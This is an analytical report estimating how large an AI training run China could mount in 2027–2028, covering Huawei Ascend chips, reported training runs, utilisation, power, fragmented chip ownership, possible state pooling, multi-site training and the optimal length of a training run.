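The bandwidth figures for the two SuperPoDs are not comparable with Nvidia's. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, to any chip in the rack. Huawei achieved the same with 384 chips but, according to Epoch AI, cannot do it with thousands. The Atlas 950 instead joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can send data into the network at 1 TB/s, but data for a distant chip crosses links that many other chips share and may arrive much more slowly.

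Nobody outside Huawei can calculate how much more slowly, because Huawei does not publish the bandwidth between distant chips or between the two halves of the system. Epoch AI therefore considers the headline figure almost uninformative about work spread across the whole SuperPoD.

Nvidia's bandwidth also falls sharply outside the rack, from 900 gigabytes a second per chip to 100. Huawei's links between distant chips would have to lose 90% of the headline figure to be that slow. An Ascend 950 does about a fifth as much arithmetic as a B300, so it needs less data to stay busy. Google already connects 9,216 of its own chips in a network where speed depends on their positions. So the design is reasonable, and Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia. How well it works will depend on whether the software can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring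 chips.

Mixture-of-experts models may suit these systems quite well. With thousands of chips in one network, each chip can hold fewer experts, which eases the shortage of memory. But a SuperPoD needs many more optical connections than a rack does, and optical connections fail more often than copper ones. Manufacturing may also be difficult, since Nvidia had trouble making racks of only 72 chips.

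Even the largest SuperPoD provides only a small share of the compute a frontier run needs. A run at the low end of the projections for mid-2027 would need about 840,000 H100s for six months, equivalent to 54 Atlas 960 SuperPoDs. Huawei would have to connect them with slower networks, as Nvidia does with its racks.

### Training runs on Chinese chips

Almost all the evidence comes from the companies that trained the models or made the chips. The FLOP figures in the table are based on six operations per active parameter per token.

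| Model | Chips | Utilisation | Training compute | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (April 2025) | 8,192 Ascends | over 50% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (May 2025) | about 6,000 Ascends | 30% | no estimate | Huawei |
| DeepSeek R2 | Ascends, number unknown | unknown | run not completed | Secondary reports |
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | Ascends for part of the training | unknown | unknown | Reuters |
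| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | 50,000 Chinese chips | over 30% while running | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Meituan; utilisation second-hand |
| DeepSeek V5 | Ascends, number unknown | unknown | still training | Reuters |

The main evidence against Huawei's Ascend chips is DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Some accounts name V4 as the model. R2 seems more likely, since DeepSeek did release V4 and reportedly did some of its training on Ascends, but the accounts may describe a single project whose name changed. Either way, the failure predates both the Ascend 950 and LongCat-2.0, so it is weak evidence of what a developer could do in 2027.

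Huawei's runs show that Ascends could train large models in 2025, at least with Huawei's engineers in charge. Pangu Ultra was a full pre-training run on 13.2 trillion tokens. If its chips were 910Bs, the run would have taken about 80 days at 50% utilisation. Huawei kept improving its software afterwards. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35% relative increase in utilisation, although that model was smaller and needed less communication between chips.

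Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Image generators usually need much less compute than leading language models, so this adds little evidence about whether Ascend chips can handle large runs.

Huawei did not say which stages of DeepSeek V4's training used its chips, and Tech Buzz China finds no proof that pre-training did. Reinforcement learning is more likely to have used them, because separate groups of chips can generate the model's answers without exchanging much data, as they do when serving users. If reinforcement learning's share of training compute keeps growing, Huawei's Ascend chips will suit a larger part of a frontier run.

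### LongCat-2.0

The food delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. Meituan said it had trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips, but did not name the chipmaker (Reuters, "China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips", in *The Standard*).

The model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* lists about 48 billion active parameters per token and more than 35 trillion training tokens. Six times 48 billion times 35 trillion is 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Tech Buzz China's estimate. The true total is somewhat higher because the formula ignores some operations, such as those that relate each token to the earlier ones. The model's full count of 1.6 trillion parameters makes the run sound larger than it was, since training would have taken 33 times as much compute if every parameter were active for each token.

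Meituan's figures also allow a rough estimate of utilisation. *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's account by the software company Tabbit, says pre-training took more than a month. If 50,000 chips ran for 31 days, each averaged about 75 trillion FLOP per second, or 20% of a 910B's peak speed. Meituan also says the run took "millions of accelerator-days". If this means at least two million, the chips averaged no more than about 15% of peak speed.

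An average utilisation of 20% is compatible with the reported figure of over 30%. Developers normally measure utilisation while the run is making progress, so the average could be lower because about a third of the total time was lost to failures, restarts and other interruptions. Tech Buzz China assumes a loss of 25–60%. Meituan says it never had to return to a much earlier version of the model, which suggests that it handled failures well but doesn't show that they were rare.

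The estimate of 20% depends on which chip Meituan used. Tech Buzz China thinks it was similar to the Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB of memory, and rules out the 910C because it has 128 GB. But the 910C consists of two processors with 64 GB each, and Meituan may have counted them separately. According to Tabbit, Meituan grouped up to 48 machines in a fast network. With eight chips per machine, that would be 384 chips, the number in Huawei's CloudMatrix, which uses 910Cs. If Meituan had 25,000 910Cs and counted each as two, the estimate still holds. If it had 50,000 whole 910Cs, the estimate would fall to 10%.

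An estimate that doesn't use the chip's peak speed also shows that the run is plausible. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE on 6,000 chips at 1.46 million tokens a second. At the same speed per chip, 50,000 chips would process 35 trillion tokens in 33 days, which fits "more than a month" well. The estimate is rough because the models differ.

LongCat-2.0 also works, so the chips must have calculated accurately enough. In Meituan's own tests, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Outside tests place it lower, near smaller models such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Tech Buzz China.

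Meituan's run is better evidence about reliability than about computing power. Keeping 50,000 chips working together is a problem similar in scale to the one OpenAI faced with GPT-4.5, which used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. But 50,000 910Bs are only as fast as 19,000 H100s, and Meituan used no more training compute than Huawei did for Pangu Ultra, despite using six times as many chips. The smallest projection for the largest run of mid-2027, 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is about 450 times the compute of either run.

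### A realistic utilisation figure

Tech Buzz China estimates that one GB300, Nvidia's B300 in its rack system, does as much training as eight to ten Ascend 910Cs or 950DTs. The GB300's peak speed is only 3.3 times the 910C's and 5 times the 950DT's, so the Ascends would get about a third to two thirds of the utilisation that Nvidia's chips do. If Nvidia's chips reach 35%, the Ascends would reach 12–22%, a range that includes the estimate for LongCat-2.0. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because Tech Buzz China based its estimate partly on Pangu Ultra MoE and on its own assumptions about lost time.

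For training a large mixture-of-experts model on Ascend chips, 20% utilization therefore seems a better assumption than 35% until a developer publishes a higher figure. At 20%, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 910Cs would take 385 days, compared with 220 at 35%. Better software could bring utilization closer to 30% by 2028, while a much larger cluster would tend to lower it.

DeepSeek's V5 will be the most informative test. In a leaked transcript from July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. If these are 950DTs and DeepSeek trains in 8-bit precision, they could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months at 20% utilisation. That would be five times the compute of the LongCat-2.0 run and a tenth of Grok 4's. DeepSeek may have more chips by now, and it may still do part of the work on Nvidia hardware.

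Alibaba's move towards its own T-Head chips for the next Qwen models is harder to judge, since neither the size of the runs nor the number of chips is public. Alibaba will probably have to train each model on one type of chip. Tech Buzz China finds little public evidence that anyone can combine chips from several Chinese companies in one training run, which is difficult because the chips use different software, networks and number formats. Alibaba could still use the other chips for experiments and for serving models.

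### Electricity

Older Ascend chips use a lot of power for the computing capacity they provide. Tech Buzz China estimates that 16,000 chips in CloudMatrix systems use about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. For 910Cs, that is about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.9 for xAI's Colossus 2, based on Epoch AI's estimates of its power and computing capacity. After also accounting for lower utilisation, a 910C needs about four times as much electricity as Colossus 2 to do the same training.

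The 950DT should be better. Tech Buzz China estimates that it uses about as much energy per token generated as a GB300. However, a GB300 generates tokens about three times as fast as a 950DT and trains eight to ten times as fast. If each chip draws the same power when training as when generating tokens, the 950DT would need roughly three times as much electricity as the GB300 to do the same training.

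This handicap matters much less than the shortage of chips. A training run of 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on 910Cs at 20% utilisation would use about 12 terawatt-hours. China generates roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice as much as the United States, so the run would take about 0.1% of one year's supply. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost just under $1 billion. To finish in six months, the developer would need about 1.9 million chips. At $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, they would cost $38 billion.

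Delivering that much power to one place would be harder. Using 12 terawatt-hours over six months requires an average of about 2.7 gigawatts, more than two and a half times the capacity of the largest American AI data centre in November 2026. A Chinese developer would probably have to split such a run across several sites.

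## How large a run China could mount in 2027 and 2028

China will start 2027 with about 3 million H100e inside its borders. If all of them ran one training run for 120 days at 35% utilisation, they could do about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than twice the threefold projection for mid-2027. But one of the largest known Chinese data centres has about 4% of that stock. The size of a Chinese run therefore depends more on how much compute one developer can bring together than on the national total.

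### Scattered chips

Chinese developers have several kinds of chip. ChinaTalk counts about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs at the end of 2025, which provided 500,000 H100e, or just over a quarter of the compute then in China. Another 600,000 of the older 910Bs provided 200,000 H100e. The remaining Chinese chips came from at least nine companies and added only about 200,000 H100e. Alibaba's T-Head, for example, had sold 470,000 chips, but they were so slow that they provided only 70,500 H100e.

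Since a training run normally uses one type of chip, the number of each type matters more than the total. If one developer acquired every 910C made by the end of 2025, it could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 120 days at 35% utilisation, or 1.0 × 10²⁷ at a more realistic 20%.

Ownership is just as divided. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* summarises Chinese press reports on who was building data centres in 2024. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were on course for more than 130 billion yuan of capital spending. State-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom planned to spend 84.5 billion yuan on computing, and local governments and other state-owned firms at least 27.5 billion. Many of these buyers did not know how to run a large cluster. In the first half of 2024, customers used only 32% of the hours available at China's AI computing centres.

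An Lin, who directs a research centre at Alibaba Cloud, distinguished real clusters from "fake" and "pseudo" ones. A company with a "fake" cluster owns 10,000 chips but keeps them in several places, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each. In a "pseudo" cluster, the chips share a building but work on different models. All of these chips count towards the national stock, but they are little use for a large run unless they can work together on the same model.

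The government reacted by refusing energy quotas for most new data centres outside eight designated hubs. The market has also consolidated. Alvin Graylin, who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, writes that far fewer models were on show than a year earlier, when there were more than 100 (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Fewer developers should mean more chips for each, so the evidence from 2024 probably overstates how scattered new chips are, though it still describes many of the old ones fairly.

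### Training against serving

A developer also needs chips to serve its existing models. ChinaTalk's second estimate of Chinese compute, which starts from demand, is the only detailed attempt to separate serving from training. ChinaTalk estimates that 237,000 H100e are actively serving users. Because demand varies over the day and companies keep spare capacity, it assumes that chips set aside for serving are busy 55% of the time, which implies a total of about 431,000 H100e. It also estimates that training took 298 million H100e-hours a year, which implies another 128,000 H100e if training clusters run for four months a year and are busy for 80% of that time.

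On these figures, 77% of the chips in regular use were for serving. All Chinese developers together used only about a fifth more chip-hours for training in a year than Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4. This comparison is not very reliable, because the training figure starts from one run that DeepSeek disclosed, adds half for suspected underreporting, and multiplies by a guess at how many runs other developers carried out.

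The same estimate gets from 558,000 H100e in regular use to a national total of 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of the fleet is working at any time, with the rest in transit, in reserve or between runs. If that were right, a determined developer could find plenty of spare chips. The total would be only 1.9 million if the true share were 30%.

Chinese companies acted in 2026 as if they had little usable capacity to spare. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Zhipu limited sales of its coding subscription to 20% of earlier levels in January, raised prices in February and March, and gave users refunds in April. ByteDance repeatedly restricted access to its Doubao model and turned off one of its phone features over the Spring Festival holiday to free up chips. DeepSeek had an outage of nearly 12 hours in late March. If the idle chips exist, they are probably too slow, scattered or badly managed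 to help even with serving models, which is easier than training them.

Demand for serving could also grow faster than the supply of chips. ChinaTalk notes that global use of AI models, measured in tokens, has grown about fivefold a year. If Chinese demand grew that much in 2026 and efficiency did not improve, serving would require about 2.2 million H100e by year-end, or nearly three quarters of the stock. Companies can raise prices and ration access, as they already do, but they cannot stop serving. Graylin reports that foreign customers now provide much of Chinese labs' growth in revenue.

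So far, Chinese developers have tried to use different chips for training models and for serving them. Blablová and Rahman note that ByteDance and Tencent planned to serve models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Epoch AI (2026) studied job advertisements from Chinese AI companies and guesses that domestic chips are often used to serve models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Graylin heard in Shanghai that frontier training still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips that Chinese labs accessed through partners abroad.

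If the November 2026 rule ends most of that access, developers will have to move training onto chips that now serve users, or onto the better Nvidia chips already in China. Those Nvidia chips amount to about 780,000 H100e, based on Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's count of H800s, a version of the H100 with slower networking. Together they could perform 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 120 days at 35% utilisation, or twice that at 8-bit precision. But many companies own them, and owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to reveal where they are.

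### The largest known sites

Satellite images give a more direct idea of how much compute China has in one place. The table lists three Chinese sites and the two largest American ones, using Epoch AI's estimates. The last column shows how large a training run each site could complete in 120 days at 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision if it ran nothing else.

| Site | Main chips | H100e now | Projected H100e | FLOP in 120 days (now) |
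|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 388,000 (Q3 2027) | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 141,000 (Q1 2028) | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | no increase | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia | 1,019,000 | | 3.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 1,475,000 | | 5.3 × 10²⁷ |

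The largest American site has twelve times as much compute as the VNET campus. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) suggests that ByteDance owns and uses the chips there, but calls this speculative. VNET, a data-centre company, has said the campus is intended for large language models, including training them. At 35% utilisation, the campus could almost complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 120 days. At 20%, which is more likely for 910Cs, it would complete about half of the run in that time.

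VNET's planned expansion would bring the campus to 388,000 H100e, enough to perform 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 120 days at 20% utilisation, or 1.4 × 10²⁷ at 35%. Epoch AI bases this projection on the buildings and their power supply, so the extra compute depends on chips being available. Filling the new buildings would take 265,000 H100e, more than a third of what Huawei might make in 2027. Construction has also slowed. The first buildings took about a year each, but Epoch AI expects the next group to take about two years and thinks they may not all be running until early 2028.

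Power is a poor guide to a site's value for training. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts that site's power at 169 megawatts. That is three quarters of the VNET campus's power, but the site has only a quarter of the compute because its H20 chips, though good at serving models, are slow at arithmetic. The compute column is itself an upper limit on what one training run could use, since Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them.

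### The central calculation

In 120 days at 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision, one H100e can perform about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing a run's total FLOP by this number gives how many H100e the run needs. The next table applies this calculation, which is not a forecast, to the largest known run of 2025 and to the threefold and fivefold growth projections.

The final column compares the 16-bit, 35% requirement with China's domestic stock around when the run would have to start. For 2027, the stock is 3 million H100e, including a small allowance for foreign chips that arrived in 2026. For 2028, it is 4 million, because Chinese factories might add 0.9 million in 2027 and smuggling would add some more. The factory estimate assumes that Huawei makes about 730,000 H100e and still accounts for four fifths of the industry's output. The stock excludes rented chips because of the November rule.

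| Run | Size (FLOP) | H100e at 16 bits, 35% | H100e at 8 bits, 35% | H100e at 16 bits, 20% | Share of Chinese stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known run of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.14 million | 0.07 million | 0.24 million | 5% |
| Mid-2027, threefold growth | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.25 million | 0.63 million | 2.2 million | 42% |
| Mid-2027, fivefold growth | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 3.5 million | 1.7 million | 6.1 million | 116% |
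| Mid-2028, threefold growth | 1.35 × 10²⁸ | 3.8 million | 1.9 million | 6.6 million | 94% |
| Mid-2028, fivefold growth | 6 × 10²⁸ | 17 million | 8.4 million | 29 million | 420% |

When Epoch AI introduced its data-centre directory, no earlier than the autumn of 2025, it estimated that the largest run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100e if trends held. That falls between the two 2027 projections and would take more than 80% of China's stock at the start of 2027.

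Reversing the same calculation gives the largest run China could complete in 120 days with a given share of its chips, again at 16 bits and 35% utilisation. The 6 million row is an optimistic case for 2028 in which Chinese developers keep their rented chips, Beijing lets in the H200s reported to be in Hong Kong, and smuggling continues at a high rate.

| Stock (H100e) | 5% in one run | 20% in one run | 50% in one run |
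|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million (start of 2027) | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 million (start of 2028) | 7.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 7.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 6 million (2028, optimistic) | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |

China could match the largest known run of 2025 with 5% of its stock, but it would need 42% to match even the threefold projection for mid-2027. By 2028, half of the stock would provide only about half of what that projection requires, because the projected runs grow threefold in a year while the stock grows by a third.

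Training at 8-bit precision would double every figure in this second table, and utilisation of 20% would cut each by 43%. Together, the two changes would raise the figures by 14%. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to what Ascend 950s and their successors could do at 8 bits with the utilisation seen so far. It overstates what the 910C could do, because that chip has no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and the 910C makes up a large part of the stock.

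Of the three shares, 5% looks achievable for a large company acting alone, and is slightly more than the VNET campus has now. A 20% share is much harder, because a company with a quarter of all the chips in China would have to put 80% of them into one run and serve its users with the rest. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra used about 100,000 Blackwells, equivalent to about 230,000 H100s, or 13% of the compute OpenAI had at the start of 2026. A 50% share would require a national project.

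Without state help, the largest Chinese run of 2027 would therefore probably use between 5 × 10²⁶ and 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP over 120 days, which would take 5–10% of the stock. A longer run could be larger.

### DeepSeek's planned data centre

DeepSeek is planning a cluster large enough for a run near the bottom of that range. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the company wants to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. That is ten times the number of Huawei chips DeepSeek reportedly had in July, and half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

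At about half an H100e each, the chips would equal 80,000 H100e and could perform 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 120 days at 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision. That is just over half of Grok 4's training compute and nearly 30 times that of LongCat-2.0. Lockwood lists slightly higher speeds for the fastest version of the chip, 547 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits and 1,034 trillion at 8 bits. At those speeds, the cluster could perform 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16 bits or 6 × 10²⁶ at 8 bits. At 20% utilisation, the 8-bit figure falls to 3.4 × 10²⁶. Huawei also sells two slower versions with fewer working cores, so the real total could be lower.

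DeepSeek currently plans to use these chips to serve its models, not to train new ones. The 950DT has the fast memory that training needs, so DeepSeek could use the cluster for a four-month training run if it were willing to turn users away. But a lack of compute caused an outage at the company in March, and the plan suggests that it considers serving the more urgent use even for its best Chinese chips.

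The cluster will also come late. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* puts the site's power at roughly one gigawatt and reports that part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028. A 120-day run there could hardly finish before the spring of 2028. The largest runs elsewhere would by then be more than 30 times as large, on the threefold projection.

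The first 160,000 chips would fill only part of the site. Huawei's Horinger campus has a building due to hold the same chip, and Epoch AI's figures for it imply about 1.8 kilowatts per 950DT. At that rate, 160,000 chips would use less than 300 megawatts, and a full gigawatt would support about 560,000, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That many chips could perform 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 120 days. To fill the site, Huawei would need to supply DeepSeek with more 950DTs than it is likely to have made for all its customers in 2026.

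### Pooling by the state

The Chinese government could in principle put far more than 5% of the country's chips into one run. It already owns the telecom operators, and Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and expects the state to support it in the long term. DeepSeek would be an obvious choice to lead a national project.

The largest known government plan is meant to widen access to computing power rather than to support a frontier training run. *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a network of linked data centres. The network would connect scattered sites by 2028 so that more companies could use them, in fields such as healthcare and transport. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres,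 and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. The plan was at an early stage, and the government had not confirmed it.

Public statements describe a similar goal. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports on a "decades-long" effort to make computing as easy to obtain as electricity. According to Tom's Hardware, one part of the network, a group of data centres near Wuhu, is supposed to give users in Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing faster responses. A grid that lets thousands of customers find spare chips spreads compute out, and a national training run would have to take chips away from many of them.

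Chip supply would be a bigger obstacle than money. The plan would provide about $59 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the VNET campus at about $68,000 per H100e, including the buildings. At that rate, the plan would pay for 860,000 H100e a year, almost exactly Huawei's expected output in 2026. Spending more would mostly raise prices until Huawei could make more chips.

The government would find it easier to direct new chips to one developer than to collect old ones. Installed chips belong to companies that depend on them, and moving them means building a new site, which took VNET at least a year. A merged cluster for a run starting in early 2028 would need its buildings under construction by about the beginning of 2027. New chips need a site in any case. If Huawei makes about 350,000 H100e of chips with Chinese HBM in 2027 and they all go to one project, that project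 could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 120 days at 16 bits and 35% utilisation, or 1.4 × 10²⁷ at 8 bits and 20%. This would be the largest Chinese run by a wide margin, but less than a third of the threefold projection for mid-2027, and it could not start until 2028.

The government may be preparing for tighter control. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the industry ministry can now monitor computing power across the whole country, and a government that wanted to requisition chips would need to know where they are. But the ministry presents the monitoring as part of the national network, and telling ByteDance to stop serving Doubao for four months would be a much bigger step.

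### Training across several sites

If a developer cannot move its chips to one site, it can try to connect them across sites. The simplest method is to train one copy of the model at each site in parallel, so that the sites only have to exchange updates to the model after each step.

The amount of data is large but manageable. Suppose two sites, each with 70,000 H100e, together train a model with a trillion parameters, all of which are used for every token. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes after each step. If a step covers 50 million tokens, the computation takes about six seconds at 35% utilisation, so each site would have to send about 2.6 terabits per second to keep up. One pair of modern optical fibres can carry several times that. Distance adds little delay, since a signal travels 2,000 kilometres in about ten milliseconds.

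Sparse models are much harder to spread over several sites. LongCat-2.0 uses only 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Training such a model on the same two sites, with the same amount of text per step, would involve exchanging 1.6 times as many corrections but doing only about a twentieth of the arithmetic. It would therefore need about 33 times the bandwidth, or nearly 90 terabits per second. A shortage of chips pushes developers towards sparse models because they save arithmetic, even though they are the hardest to train across scattered sites.

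Adding chips has a similar effect, because ten times as many chips finish a step ten times as fast and need ten times the bandwidth, unless each step covers more text. Developers can also let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before merging the copies. Merging once every 100 steps cuts the traffic 100-fold, but the copies diverge between merges, and the model may learn less from the same computation.

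OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several sites, which is the most useful precedent for this method and shows that it works for a run of roughly 1 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. China has built a network that could serve the same purpose. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a test facility that began operating in December 2025 and links 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre. It repeats a claim that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a vendor's blog and not a strong source, and the figure means little without the model size and chip count, because a small job is easy to spread across sites.

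Inner Mongolia is the best place to try this on a large scale. The VNET campus and DeepSeek's planned site are both in Ulanqab, and Huawei's Horinger campus is in neighbouring Hohhot. If all three were complete in early 2028, with DeepSeek's first 160,000 chips installed, they would have about 610,000 H100e. Running together for 120 days, they could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 20% utilisation or 2.2 × 10²⁷ at 35%. The threefold projection for mid-2028 is six to eleven times as large. The sites would also have three owners or tenants and at least three types of Ascend chip. The faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones unless each site received a share of the work suited to its speed.

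Multi-site training therefore helps China most with runs that are somewhat too large for its biggest site. The largest projected runs would need more chips than all the known sites combined contain.

Reinforcement learning is an exception to the network problem because separate groups of chips can generate the answers it needs. A developer could pre-train a model at one large site and then generate answers at a dozen smaller ones. If half of a run's compute went to reinforcement learning, the central cluster could be little more than half the size implied by the tables. But the smaller sites would have to be available, and their chips now serve users.

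### Testing the published forecasts

Blablová and Rahman concluded in mid-2025 that Huawei's chips were probably not sufficient to create leading models. Yet their theoretical total of 10²⁸ FLOP a year equals the peak output of about 320,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, that would provide 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 120 days, enough for two training runs the size of Grok 4's. Their conclusion therefore depended on how developers divided and used the chips. For the runs projected for 2027, the total supply is also a constraint.

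*AI 2027* puts 10% of the world's compute in one Chinese project, which is more concentration than in any government plan so far. In its later defence of the scenario, the AI Futures Project expected China's share of advanced chips to stay at about 15% through 2027. It assumed that China would start merging its compute in 2026 and nearly finish by 2027. It considered these assumptions generous to China.

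China had 14% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, close to the forecast, but only with rented chips included. Its share has probably fallen a good deal since. The world had about 20 million H100e then, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add 23 million in 2026. A domestic Chinese stock of 3 million would be at most 7% of that total. A project with 10% of the world's compute would need at least 4.3 million H100e, more than there are in China.

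The forecast for the leading American company has held up better. OpenAI could start 2027 with about 7 million H100e, or up to 16% of the world total. The AI Futures Project expected 15–20%. If China pooled two thirds of its domestic stock, as in the scenario, its project would have 2 million H100e. OpenAI would then have 3.5 times as much compute as China's project, compared with 1.5 to 2 times in the forecast.

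The difference changes the predicted delay. If the compute used in frontier runs grows fourfold a year, a factor of 1.5 to 2 corresponds to a lag of about three and a half to six months, which matches the three to six months in *AI 2027*. A factor of 3.5 corresponds to about 11 months. The lag in capability could be shorter or longer than the lag in compute.

Even so, a pooled project of 2 million H100e could perform 7.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 120 days if it did nothing else. That is within the likely range for the world's largest runs in mid-2027, 4.5 to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The scenario's claim that a unified China could stay near the frontier in 2027 is therefore plausible even with the lower estimate of China's chips. The merger is harder to believe, because it would have to be nearly complete already for a run to finish by the middle of the year.

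Lennart Heim argued in RAND's commentary that scarce compute limits how many projects a country can support before it prevents any single one. The tables allow a rough test of this. At the start of 2027, China's whole domestic stock could support 21 simultaneous runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so he is clearly right at the scale of 2025. It could support two runs of the size given by the threefold projection for mid-2027, but less than one at the fivefold projection. China could support one run at the threefold projection for mid-2028 if it used every chip in the country. Heim expected the controls to affect single runs more as clusters grew, and on these figures they begin to constrain single runs in 2027 or 2028.

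## Whether a longer run can make up for fewer chips

A developer with half as many chips can finish a training run of a given size in about twice the time. A longer run is therefore a good substitute for chips when the goal is a run of fixed size. It helps much less when the goal is to match the world's largest runs, because those keep growing while the developer trains. If they grow fivefold a year, extending a four-month run to the best possible length makes it only 17% larger relative to them.

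### Reaching a fixed target

At 20% utilisation, VNET's campus in Inner Mongolia would take about 240 days to match the largest known run of 2025. With twice the chips, it would take about 120 days.

The smaller cluster may do slightly better than this, because chips work less efficiently in large groups. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) measured this loss for OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. When they processed eight times as much game data in each training step, using correspondingly more machines, the system reached the same skill only about 2.5 times as fast. They tested only early training and expected the speedup to improve later. Language models also lose efficiency in larger clusters, though probably much less.

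A very long calculation can finish sooner if it starts later, on better chips. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when this happens for a calculation of fixed size and budget, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. If computers double in speed every 18 months, starting later is quicker only when the calculation would take more than 26 months on today's machines. AI chips have recently improved at about the same rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which raises the threshold to 30 months. No developer is likely to plan a run that long, so a Chinese developer that wants to reach a fixed number of FLOP should start as soon as it has the chips.

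The answer changes if the developer wants to reach a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed while it waits. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, the developer finishes sooner by waiting whenever the run would otherwise take more than 8.6 months. If a run started now would take two years, the developer would finish soonest by waiting about nine months and then training for 8.6 months, a little over 17 months in total.

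### Where the nine-month limit comes from

The same 8.6 months is Epoch AI's estimate of the longest run that makes economic sense, rounded to nine months in most discussions. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, introduced the underlying model. A developer wants the best model it can get by a deadline T and has a fixed amount of money for chips. If it starts at time S, it can train for T − S. But a later start gives it better chips and algorithms, which improve at a continuous rate g. The useful compute it gets by the deadline is proportional to:

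**exp(gS) × (T − S)**

A developer that starts a day later loses one day of training, but each remaining day is slightly more productive. The delay is worthwhile only if the run is long enough that one day is a small part of it. The two effects balance when the run lasts 1/g.

The value of g is the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly improvements. If hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, g is 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40, so the best run lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because it is unsure how fast algorithms improve. With the newer hardware figure of 1.49, the best run would last 8.0 months.

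Sevilla and colleagues calculated several versions in 2022 and added one in May 2026:

| What improves over time | Chips added during the run? | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
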